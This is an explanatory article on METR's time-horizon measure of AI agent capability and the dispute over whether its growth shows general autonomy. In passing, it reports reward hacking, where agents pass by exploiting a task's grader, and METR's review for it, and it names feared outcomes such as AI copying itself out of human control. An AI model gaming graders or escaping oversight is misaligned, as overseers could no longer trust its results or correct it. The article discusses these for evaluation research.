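# The dispute over whether AI agent benchmark gains show general autonomy

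## How AI agents are tested and what the time horizon measures

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks in steps using tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Agents score higher every year on tests made of longer and harder tasks, most of them in software, but researchers disagree about what this shows. Some think agents are gaining general autonomy, the ability to pursue varied, long tasks in open settings without human help. Others think agents are mostly getting better at work that comes with complete instructions and an answer that a program can check. The disagreement matters to people who assess AI risks because some of the outcomes they fear, such as a system developing weapons by itself or copying itself out of human control, would require many steps in settings that nobody has set up as a test. Many developers of leading models have also committed to choosing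 safeguards based on measured capabilities, so a misleading test can lead to the wrong safeguards.

Much of the argument is about a chart that METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, first published in March 2025. It plots the length of the tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite the chart as a sign that machines will soon be able to do most skilled human work, and people worried about AI safety cite it as a sign of catastrophe, though it measures neither lost jobs nor the chance of an AI takeover. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far weaker performance on real work than extrapolations of the chart predict.

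### From one task to a suite

One of METR's tasks, munge_data, is to write a Python script that converts data from one layout to another. The instructions leave out the conversion rules, so whoever does the task has to infer them from a handful of example files. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open the example files or run the script. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used a very simple scaffold for most models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper behind METR's chart. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. On munge_data, an agent might list the example files, open two of them, draft a script,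 run it, read the error message and fix the faulty line. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

Some models got more help. OpenAI's o1, for example, seemed to struggle with tools in the plain setup, so the researchers gave it a scaffold in which the model drafts a plan and then proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it. The model scores each command twice, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average score. Each test result therefore measures a model and its scaffold together.

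A program in the task environment, rather than a person, scores the submitted work from 0 to 1. On many tasks the only possible scores are 0 and 1. On tasks that give partial credit, the researchers set a pass mark that represents human performance. Automatic scoring makes the tests easy to run and repeat, but Kwa and colleagues point out that these tasks have to prescribe the form of the solution, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments.

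A task suite is a collection of such tasks. The first one behind the chart, which METR now calls TH1, held 170:

- 66 very short tasks that take people between 1 and 30 seconds. One of them asks which of four files most likely contains a password, and one of the four bears the name "credentials.txt".
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. At the longer end, an eight-hour task asks for a 30-fold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies, by means of custom code for graphics chips.
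- 7 tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. In one, somebody has scrambled the numbers by which a language model represents words, and the job is to recover as much of the model's performance as possible.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks from HCAST. It also dropped 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because a description had confused people, the scoring contained errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

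David Rein, a METR researcher, gave several reasons in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP for why so many of the test tasks involve software. The dangers that most concern METR depend on skill in software, cybersecurity and AI research. AI developers also concentrate on these fields, which Rein conceded could make AI look more capable than it is in other fields. Software tasks are also easier to grade, because a program can check other programs, whereas it is very hard to write one that can tell whether a piece of fiction is good.

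### How METR computes a time horizon

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. A model that gets 60% on an easy test may be weaker than one that gets 20% on a hard test, and a test stops being informative once models pass nearly all of it. Kwa and colleagues wanted a single scale that could measure both a model from 2019 and a current one, so they chose the time people need to complete a task.

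The method starts with a human baseline for each task, which is the time a skilled person took or the researchers' estimate of the time one would need. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals, most of them graduates of leading universities, with about five years of relevant experience on average. On HCAST, they worked in the same computer environment as the agents while METR recorded their screens, and they earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks in a web application that could time them to the second or better. Together, the professionals and staff made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. The researchers estimated times for the 21 tasks that had no usable human time.

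METR calculates a task's length from successful attempts only. It takes the geometric mean of their times so that a few very slow people don't have too much effect on the result. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the task counts as 60 minutes long, whereas an ordinary average would give 75. RE-Bench tasks are treated differently because participants all had eight hours to get the best score they could. Each task counts as eight hours long, and an agent passes by matching the average score of people who spent between seven and nine hours.

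Next the agents attempt the tasks, with the same tools the people had. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current routine, which uses six runs. Staff first choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small, separate set of practice tasks, then run the real ones. Afterwards they look for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

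Each agent now has a record of passes and failures on tasks of known human length. Longer tasks are harder for the models too. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates. The last step fits a curve to this pattern, separately for each agent:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the difference of the logarithms is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So h, the 50% time horizon, is the human task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

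If an agent has h = 8 hours and β = 0.6 per doubling, its predicted success rate on a one-hour task, which is three doublings shorter than eight hours, is σ(0.6 × 3) = σ(1.8), or about 86%. On a 16-hour task it is σ(−0.6), or about 35%. At the 80% horizon, σ(x) = 0.8, so x is ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and eight hours halved 2.31 times is about 1.6 hours.

So an agent with a 50% horizon of a full working day reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of a little over an hour and a half. This gap is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A steeper curve would narrow it. With β = 1.2, the same agent would have an 80% horizon of about 3.6 hours.

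The formula also gives a 99% horizon, about two and a half minutes in this example, but that figure is unreliable. A note on the measure's limitations from METR (2026), by one of the paper's main authors, estimates that measuring it properly would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Even the 80% horizon is affected by results on much harder tasks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately, and an agent that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

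Some tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four crosswords counts as two tasks. Because the choice of tasks involves luck, the researchers redraw families, tasks and runs at random many times and repeat the calculation to obtain error bars, which are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of late 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on TH1, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

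### What the number does not mean

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an agent can keep working by itself. An agent with a two-hour horizon typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, partly because it looks fewer things up and often writes a program in one go. A model could also run for days without making progress, and that would not raise its time horizon.

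An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours is expected to fail half of the eight-hour tasks in a suite like METR's, so the horizon is not a length of work that anyone can safely hand over. Such an agent can still be very useful to a programmer who can check the results quickly and discard the failures. It is useless where errors are serious or hard to notice, and according to METR's note, some such tasks require a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon does not halve the human labour, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

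The 50% success rate is also an average over quite different tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent passed about a third of them every time and failed about a third every time. Its results varied from run to run only on the remaining third, so retrying did not change the outcome on most of these tasks.

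METR measures a task's length by the time its human baseliners take. They were skilled, but they lacked the knowledge of a codebase that an employee builds up over months, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours. The time must also be spent on a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where every repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

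### The trend since 2019

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds and could do little more than pick the right file from a list. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Across the models in between, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fitted the whole period well, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) takes this steady trend as a hint that the horizon measures something real.

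The later figures below come from METR's January 2026 re-estimate on TH1.1 and from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
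| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

The time horizon grew from two seconds to twelve hours in seven years, which is a little over fourteen doublings, and the recent ones came faster. On TH1.1, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 89 days multiplies the horizon by about 17 in a year, compared with about 3.4 when it doubles every 207 days.

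Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. TH1 had given a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But TH1 also showed a faster recent pace, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, so the new tasks do not explain all of the acceleration.

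METR's researchers are more confident in the growth rate of time horizons than in any single model's horizon. If a suite happens to contain unusually hard tasks, every model's horizon comes out too low, but the growth rate hardly changes. An error in the measured horizon also affects forecasts less than an error in the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. At the doubling time they assumed, 218 days, a one-month horizon (167 working hours) would arrive 4.8 years after o1's release. That date would be 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years later if the true doubling time were twice as long.

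An independent reanalysis supports this ranking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability, because *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

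During 2026 the strongest models began to exceed what the test could measure. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite contains few tasks that such a model fails. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, already described TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new figures: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about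 a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

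## The case that benchmark gains overstate autonomy

By November 2026 the strongest agents could finish some tasks that take a skilled person a working week. Sceptics give several reasons why this falls short of general autonomy. Test makers choose tasks that a program can grade, and AI companies train their models on the same kind of task, so scores can rise faster than ability at other kinds of work. An agent that succeeds half the time is far from dependable. Software work also suits AI unusually well. And a job consists of more than tasks, so an agent that passed every test might still be unable to replace the person who does the work.

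Few sceptics give all of these equal weight. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, cares most about dependability. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor care most about the gap between what a model can do and how much it changes workplaces. All three accept that agents are getting better at software, but the writer Nathan Witkin thinks METR's chart cannot establish even that.

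### Tasks that a program can grade

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* starts from limitations that METR itself published. A program scores every task, and the agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents. Few tasks limit its resources, few punish a single mistake, and the environment usually doesn't change until the agent acts. In METR's 2025 results, no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, those with more of the complications of real work. Witkin thinks METR should have made that its main result.

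Witkin's newsletter, Arachne, returned to the problem in June 2026 with *AI's Reliability Gap*, which compares AI researchers to someone who searches under a streetlight because that is where the light is. They build tests from isolated, well-defined tasks because such tests are the easiest to build. These tests leave out much of office work, including planning, coping with ambiguity, following an organization's rules and knowing things that nobody has written down.

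METR chose tasks that need little background knowledge, partly to be fair to human baseliners who had never seen the code before. The pseudonymous blogger tuesdaybornwhale argues in *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* that this takes away an advantage people have in real jobs, and that it would be better to keep the complicated setting and hire baseliners who already know it.

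A very large task can come with most of the difficult decisions already made. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the success came from the model and how much from the people who wrote the prompt. Simple operating systems are a common student project with plenty of public examples, and Google did not report checking for copied code. Still, Rabanser and colleagues counted the project as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

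### Training on the same kind of task

The narrow choice of tasks matters more because of how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This has worked well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as when choosing a new research direction.

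The tasks that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train on. A higher score may reflect practice at that kind of problem, even if the company never trained its model on the test questions.

Arachne attributes a disproportionate share of the gains since late 2024 to this training, combined with more computing time for each answer, and argues that neither helps much outside mathematics and coding. Companies are now building practice environments for other work, such as financial modelling, which could change this, but Arachne describes two obstacles. Customers disagree about what a good result looks like, so no single grader can satisfy them all. Businesses also keep changing, and retraining a model may take months and cost millions of dollars, while a person can learn a new task in hours or days.

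### Success half the time

Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, after METR reported a 50% horizon of around 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that Mythos had "broken" the graph. Marcus answered that this was true only at 50% success, and that the model would still have plenty of room to improve if METR required 80% or 95% success on the same tasks.

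Marcus also complained that there were no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. METR's suite has far too few tasks to measure success rates that high, which are the ones that matter most to his argument.

An average success rate can also hide different kinds of failure. In a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan gave the example of an agent with a 70% success rate. It may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing on any task, which makes it nearly useless for unsupervised work.

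Repeated runs would distinguish these two agents. Over four runs, the first agent passes 70% of the tasks all four times. The second passes only 24% all four times (0.7⁴), though it passes 99% at least once. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined made this distinction. GPT-5's record on METR's two-hour tasks fell between these two patterns.

Consistency is one of four parts of reliability in Narayanan's account. The others are robustness to small changes in the setting, the ability to tell whether a task went well, and safety when something goes wrong, since a recoverable error is much less dangerous than deleting a company's database. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, presents these as a working way to measure reliability rather than a new formal definition. Narayanan reports that across about two years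 of models, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: it can be general-purpose, do high-stakes work, or run without human supervision. A company that wants a general-purpose agent for high-stakes work still needs someone to supervise it.

Arachne goes further, arguing that if agents cannot reach even 90% on realistic office work, they could not carry out the thousands of precise steps needed to take over the world. This is less convincing, because an agent that can notice and repair its mistakes does not have to get every step right the first time, and an attacker who can keep trying may need to succeed only once. One reader of the essay replied that software companies already get acceptable results from unreliable people through testing and review, and that other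 AI models could do that checking.

### From software to other work

Marcus agrees that Mythos is much better at coding than its predecessors. But he thinks many of the recent gains came from tools around the model, such as code interpreters and programs that verify results. These tools work best in coding and mathematics, where formal checks are possible. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that Mythos can do most of what a person can do in 16 hours. His example is watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly.

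He also objects to extending the trend into the future, which he calls the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby may double its weight in four months, but nobody expects it to keep doubling until it leaves for college. Progress in AI could slow because of shortages of chips or energy, or because solutions to the remaining problems can't be formally checked.

Software skill could still lead to wider ability indirectly, if agents that are good at coding can automate much of AI research and help build systems that are good at everything else. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale calls this the "coding is all you need" hypothesis and considers it the main question on which generalization depends. He or she likes the time horizon as a measure but wants researchers to test the hypothesis before they assume that gains in software will spread.

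In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Naam also calls current abilities impressive but rejects extrapolations of METR's chart.

### Jobs and tasks

Even if agents became reliable at all kinds of tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor would expect work to change slowly. They first made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform society but do not act as a separate, superintelligent species. In their account, a new capability has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organizations then have to reorganize around it, which takes longest. For example, factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam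 engines with electric generators. It took about 40 years to develop factories organized around the assembly line, which made full use of electric power.

*Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes software engineering as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. Agents have mostly compressed the middle layer, which Narayanan estimates is perhaps a third of the work. If so, an agent that did that layer instantly would cut the total work by a third, and the same team could produce about 1.5 times as much.

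Better models would not necessarily remove the outer layers. Once AI can make a decision for every company, that decision no longer gives any of them an advantage, so people move on to harder ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even if agents became trustworthy enough to work alone, societies could choose to keep people accountable through law and professional norms.

This part of the argument is about jobs more than autonomy. An agent could be capable of working alone for months even if the law still required a person to approve its work. Slow adoption also offers little protection against misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt a technology. They rely on stronger defences across society to limit that danger.

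### Whether the chart shows a trend at all

Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor could accept METR's growth rate for software and keep the rest of their argument. Witkin also rejects the growth rate. He argues that the human completion times behind it come from a small group recruited largely through METR's network and paid by the hour, and that public solutions to some tasks may have raised the models' scores.

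A common reply is that such errors change every time horizon by the same factor and so don't affect the growth rate. Witkin answers that the errors probably differ from task to task. The time estimate for a very short task cannot fall much, but a specialist might finish a long task in a fraction of the time that METR's baseliners needed. Correcting for this would reduce the estimates for long tasks and flatten the growth curve.

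Suppose, for example, that the correction leaves a one-minute task unchanged but cuts a 16-hour task to two hours. Growth over that range would then be about 6.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and a doubling time of seven months would become about ten months. This would change forecasts substantially, but the growth would still be exponential.

Witkin also objects that METR's error bars treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in those times, but Witkin doubts that any such calculation can work, because the baseliners were not a random sample and many of them did several tasks. He concludes that the chart can't support any meaningful inference. His objection is compatible with continued improvement in AI, and Arachne agrees that capability has advanced rapidly, citing a different index.

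### What would change the sceptics' minds

Witkin does not name a result that would persuade him, but his criticisms imply a better study, with a larger and properly drawn sample of engineers, more relevant expertise and tasks without public solutions. A reader of his article urged him to turn these criticisms into predictions that METR or another group could test. Arachne comes closer to setting a standard by asking why anyone expects AI to automate whole jobs when it is nowhere near 90% reliable on realistic office tasks. Arachne also calls for an index that tracks consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and acknowledges considerable uncertainty about how reliability will develop.

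Marcus finds two kinds of evidence missing, success curves at 95% or 99% and signs of progress towards broad intelligence, though he does not set a threshold either. He also names the Remote Labor Index, a test of how much online work AI can do, and expected Mythos to score below 20% on it. For tuesdaybornwhale, the useful evidence would be tests that compare AI in complicated settings with people who know those settings well, and research on how much of AI development can be automated by coding skill.

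Narayanan and Kapoor have gone furthest in designing a test of their own view. In a "shadow evaluation", an agent tackles the central question of a good, not-yet-published research paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. This method avoids both automatic grading and the risk that the answer was already online. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two such trials, in each of which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat such tests regularly as models and scaffolds improve. When METR added more open-ended tasks in November, Kapoor welcomed the change but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

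They are less clear about what would overturn their wider framework. Narayanan says it holds "unless and until" there is some break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. But he would not count every system that builds its own successor. If a system merely tried many small changes and kept the ones that scored well, he would call that "glorified hyperparameter search", a more elaborate version of the automatic tuning that researchers have used for years. He distinguishes this from replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community, but says nobody yet has a clear test for AI creativity.

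## The case that autonomy is growing and may be understated

METR's researchers accept many of the sceptics' complaints about individual tasks and scores. They still think the chart shows a real trend, because the 50% time horizon grew more than 20,000-fold between 2019 and early 2026, and few plausible errors are that large. Others make stronger claims, which METR's growth rate does not depend on. Ajeya Cotra argues that the tests have fallen behind the models, and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, expects growth to speed up.

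### Why the growth rate matters more than any one score

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons leaves entirely open whether the "true" horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It emphasizes instead that the horizon has doubled every six to seven months over the long run, and that a straight extension of this trend reaches a one-month horizon in 2030.

The note also says that uncertainty about GPT-2's horizon has little effect on the average doubling time. Measured up to the twelve-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 5.1 months if GPT-2's horizon was half a second and 6.1 months if it was three seconds.

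Errors that grow with task length, as Witkin suspects, could distort METR's estimated growth rate more, but they would have to be large to change it much. The tasks in METR's first suite span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks take half as long as METR estimates and the shortest times are right, the range spans 12 doublings instead, and the doubling time rises by only about 8%. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, worries more narrowly that METR could be misjudging how much growth sped up in 2025 if its estimates for the long tasks it never timed are wrong.

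METR's chart could also understate how fast time horizons have grown. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger baseliners did the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than an average professional would need.

*How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 fell, and that their topics were public, so a company could train for them even by accident. One reader replied that six years of earlier models and similar exponential trends in other datasets also support the trend. This evidence makes it hard to deny that agents have improved quickly at such tasks. It doesn't answer the complaint that the tasks are too tidy, since a suite that leaves out the same parts of real work every year can still show a steady trend.

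### Tests that fall behind the models

Adding harder tasks delayed the saturation of METR's test suite only briefly. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January suite cut the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon from more than four times the estimate to 2.3 times, but in February Claude Opus 4.6 was already close to the suite's limit.

Cotra looked at Opus 4.6's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She did not take the twelve-hour figure literally, but she concluded that her January forecast for the end of the year was already much too low. The chart may also lag because METR updates it only for public models, sometimes well after release, while companies use stronger ones internally. Test budgets may be smaller than what a company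 would spend on a valuable project. Agents had also already written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

Cotra's main argument is that longer projects are easier to divide into smaller tasks. Several people can't usefully split an hour of debugging, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a project of several years almost has to be divided. She compares such projects to a school mathematics test with a hundred questions, which is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If most long projects are like this, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and written records would replace the memory of a single worker.

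She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. But agents are cheap and can do tedious work for long stretches, so they can keep far more detailed records than human teams do. The approach could therefore work for a surprisingly large share of software.

Cunningham has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need ("team time") rather than the time one person would need ("solo time"). The two measures agree up to about 20 hours, because a team is hardly faster than one person on such tasks, but they could diverge quickly beyond that. An agent that improved steadily in team time would then seem to improve much faster in solo time, and METR's curve would have started to bend upward around early 2026. Cotra concluded that, for the first time, she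 saw no solid trend that would rule out the full automation of AI research soon.

METR's definition of a time horizon complicates this argument because it counts only work that must be done in sequence. If a year-long project consists of separate two-week tasks, agents could finish it without having a one-year horizon. The chart would then understate what agents can accomplish, but they would accomplish more because many agents were organized well, which METR's tasks test very little.

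### Comparing agents with people who also fail

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the fixed 50% standard. METR's own baseliners often failed the longer tasks. With their failures counted, they had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, which was already below GPT-5's 137 minutes. The post proposes a different measure, the task length up to which an agent is more reliable than those people. METR's formula gives one success curve for the agent (A) and another for the humans (H), and the curves cross at a task length t* where

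log₂ t* = (β_A log₂ h_A − β_H log₂ h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

For GPT-5, the crossing comes at about 4.5 hours. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's measure over the same period.

The result becomes unstable when the two slopes are close, because the denominator approaches zero. The baseliners' β was 0.38 and Claude Opus 4.5's was 0.40, which put the crossing at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The post warns against taking this figure seriously and shows how much it depends on the fitted human curve, which gives a 22% success rate on 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people could manage 50%, the crossing for Opus 4.5 would fall to 36 minutes. METR has said that its baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so a stronger human curve is quite plausible. The comparison shows that agents had caught up with METR's baseliners,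 which is easier than catching up with a motivated expert.

Other corrections to the horizons point in both directions:

- ErnestScribbler found that taking failed human attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%.
- METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in the task lengths could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible.
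- *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks of a given length lower the horizon more than unusually easy ones raise it.

Saturation is a better reason than these corrections to think the tests miss some ability, at least on software tasks like METR's. The corrections don't show that METR's figures are too low overall.

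### Why growth might speed up

Kwa and colleagues argued in their original paper that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, would have an infinite time horizon. No task would be too long for it. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if anyone builds AGI, the time horizon must start growing faster than exponentially before then.

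A second argument is that each doubling in task length should require less improvement than the one before. To go from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, an agent may have to learn to plan and to notice its own mistakes. But a person who can already work alone for a week probably has most of the skills that a ten-week project requires, and the argument assumes that agents are similar.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) builds this into a forecast. One parameter, d, sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last. The model measures effort in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, but the effect is easier to see in calendar time. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, all the remaining doublings together take 4/(1 − d) months. The horizon becomes infinite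 after about 27 months if d = 0.85 and after 50 months if d = 0.92. If d = 1, growth is exponential and the horizon never becomes infinite.

*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?* objects that the argument from infinity assumes its conclusion. If only accelerating growth can lead to superintelligence, the current approach to AI may not lead there. The post treats the argument about skills as more plausible, but only once agents can do a week of real work. METR's day-long tasks look more like the trial exercises employers give job applicants, and AI can already pass many of those without being able to do the job.

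Random mistakes are another obstacle, according to *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*. If an agent has a 1% chance of a fatal error in each hour's worth of work, its success rate falls to 50% on 69-hour tasks. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% extends this to 693 hours, but the horizon stays finite unless the error rate is zero. People make fatal mistakes too, so their horizons would also be finite. The argument from infinity therefore works better for the LessWrong measure, which only requires that an agent's reliability fall no faster than people's.

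So far the data give little support to either side. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to give a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons more than about 5% weight. One of the forecasters he criticized mostly agreed about the data but replied that the case for faster-than-exponential growth rests on conceptual reasons. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises by nearly the same amount with each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises more slowly. If doublings were getting easier for long tasks, the rise should also slow at the long end, although METR's suite has few tasks there. The slower rise between 2 and 30 minutes cannot explain the rapid growth of 2025, because the leading models had already passed that range.

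Heavier use of reinforcement learning could explain that growth instead. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, leaned towards this explanation in December 2025 because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too. He expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up most of the training compute, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where this training works best. The doubling time reported in November 2026 was about 3.6 months, still roughly half the long-run figure, so growth had not yet returned to its old pace.

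Autonomy could also grow faster as AI does more of the research that improves AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relies on a METR investigation which found that capabilities at Anthropic advanced about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR thought automation was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

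### How much the forecast depends on one number

The AI Futures Model predicts the arrival date of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. According to METR's January note, changing d alone can move that date from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data for choosing the right value. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* found the same problem for superintelligence. With the model's default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 moved the predicted arrival from July 2034 to some time after 2045.

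The starting speed also matters. With Kokotajlo's settings, ordinary exponential growth delays the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the more recent doubling time of about four months, the date moves up to 2030. An early date is therefore possible without faster-than-exponential growth, but only if the recent pace lasts.

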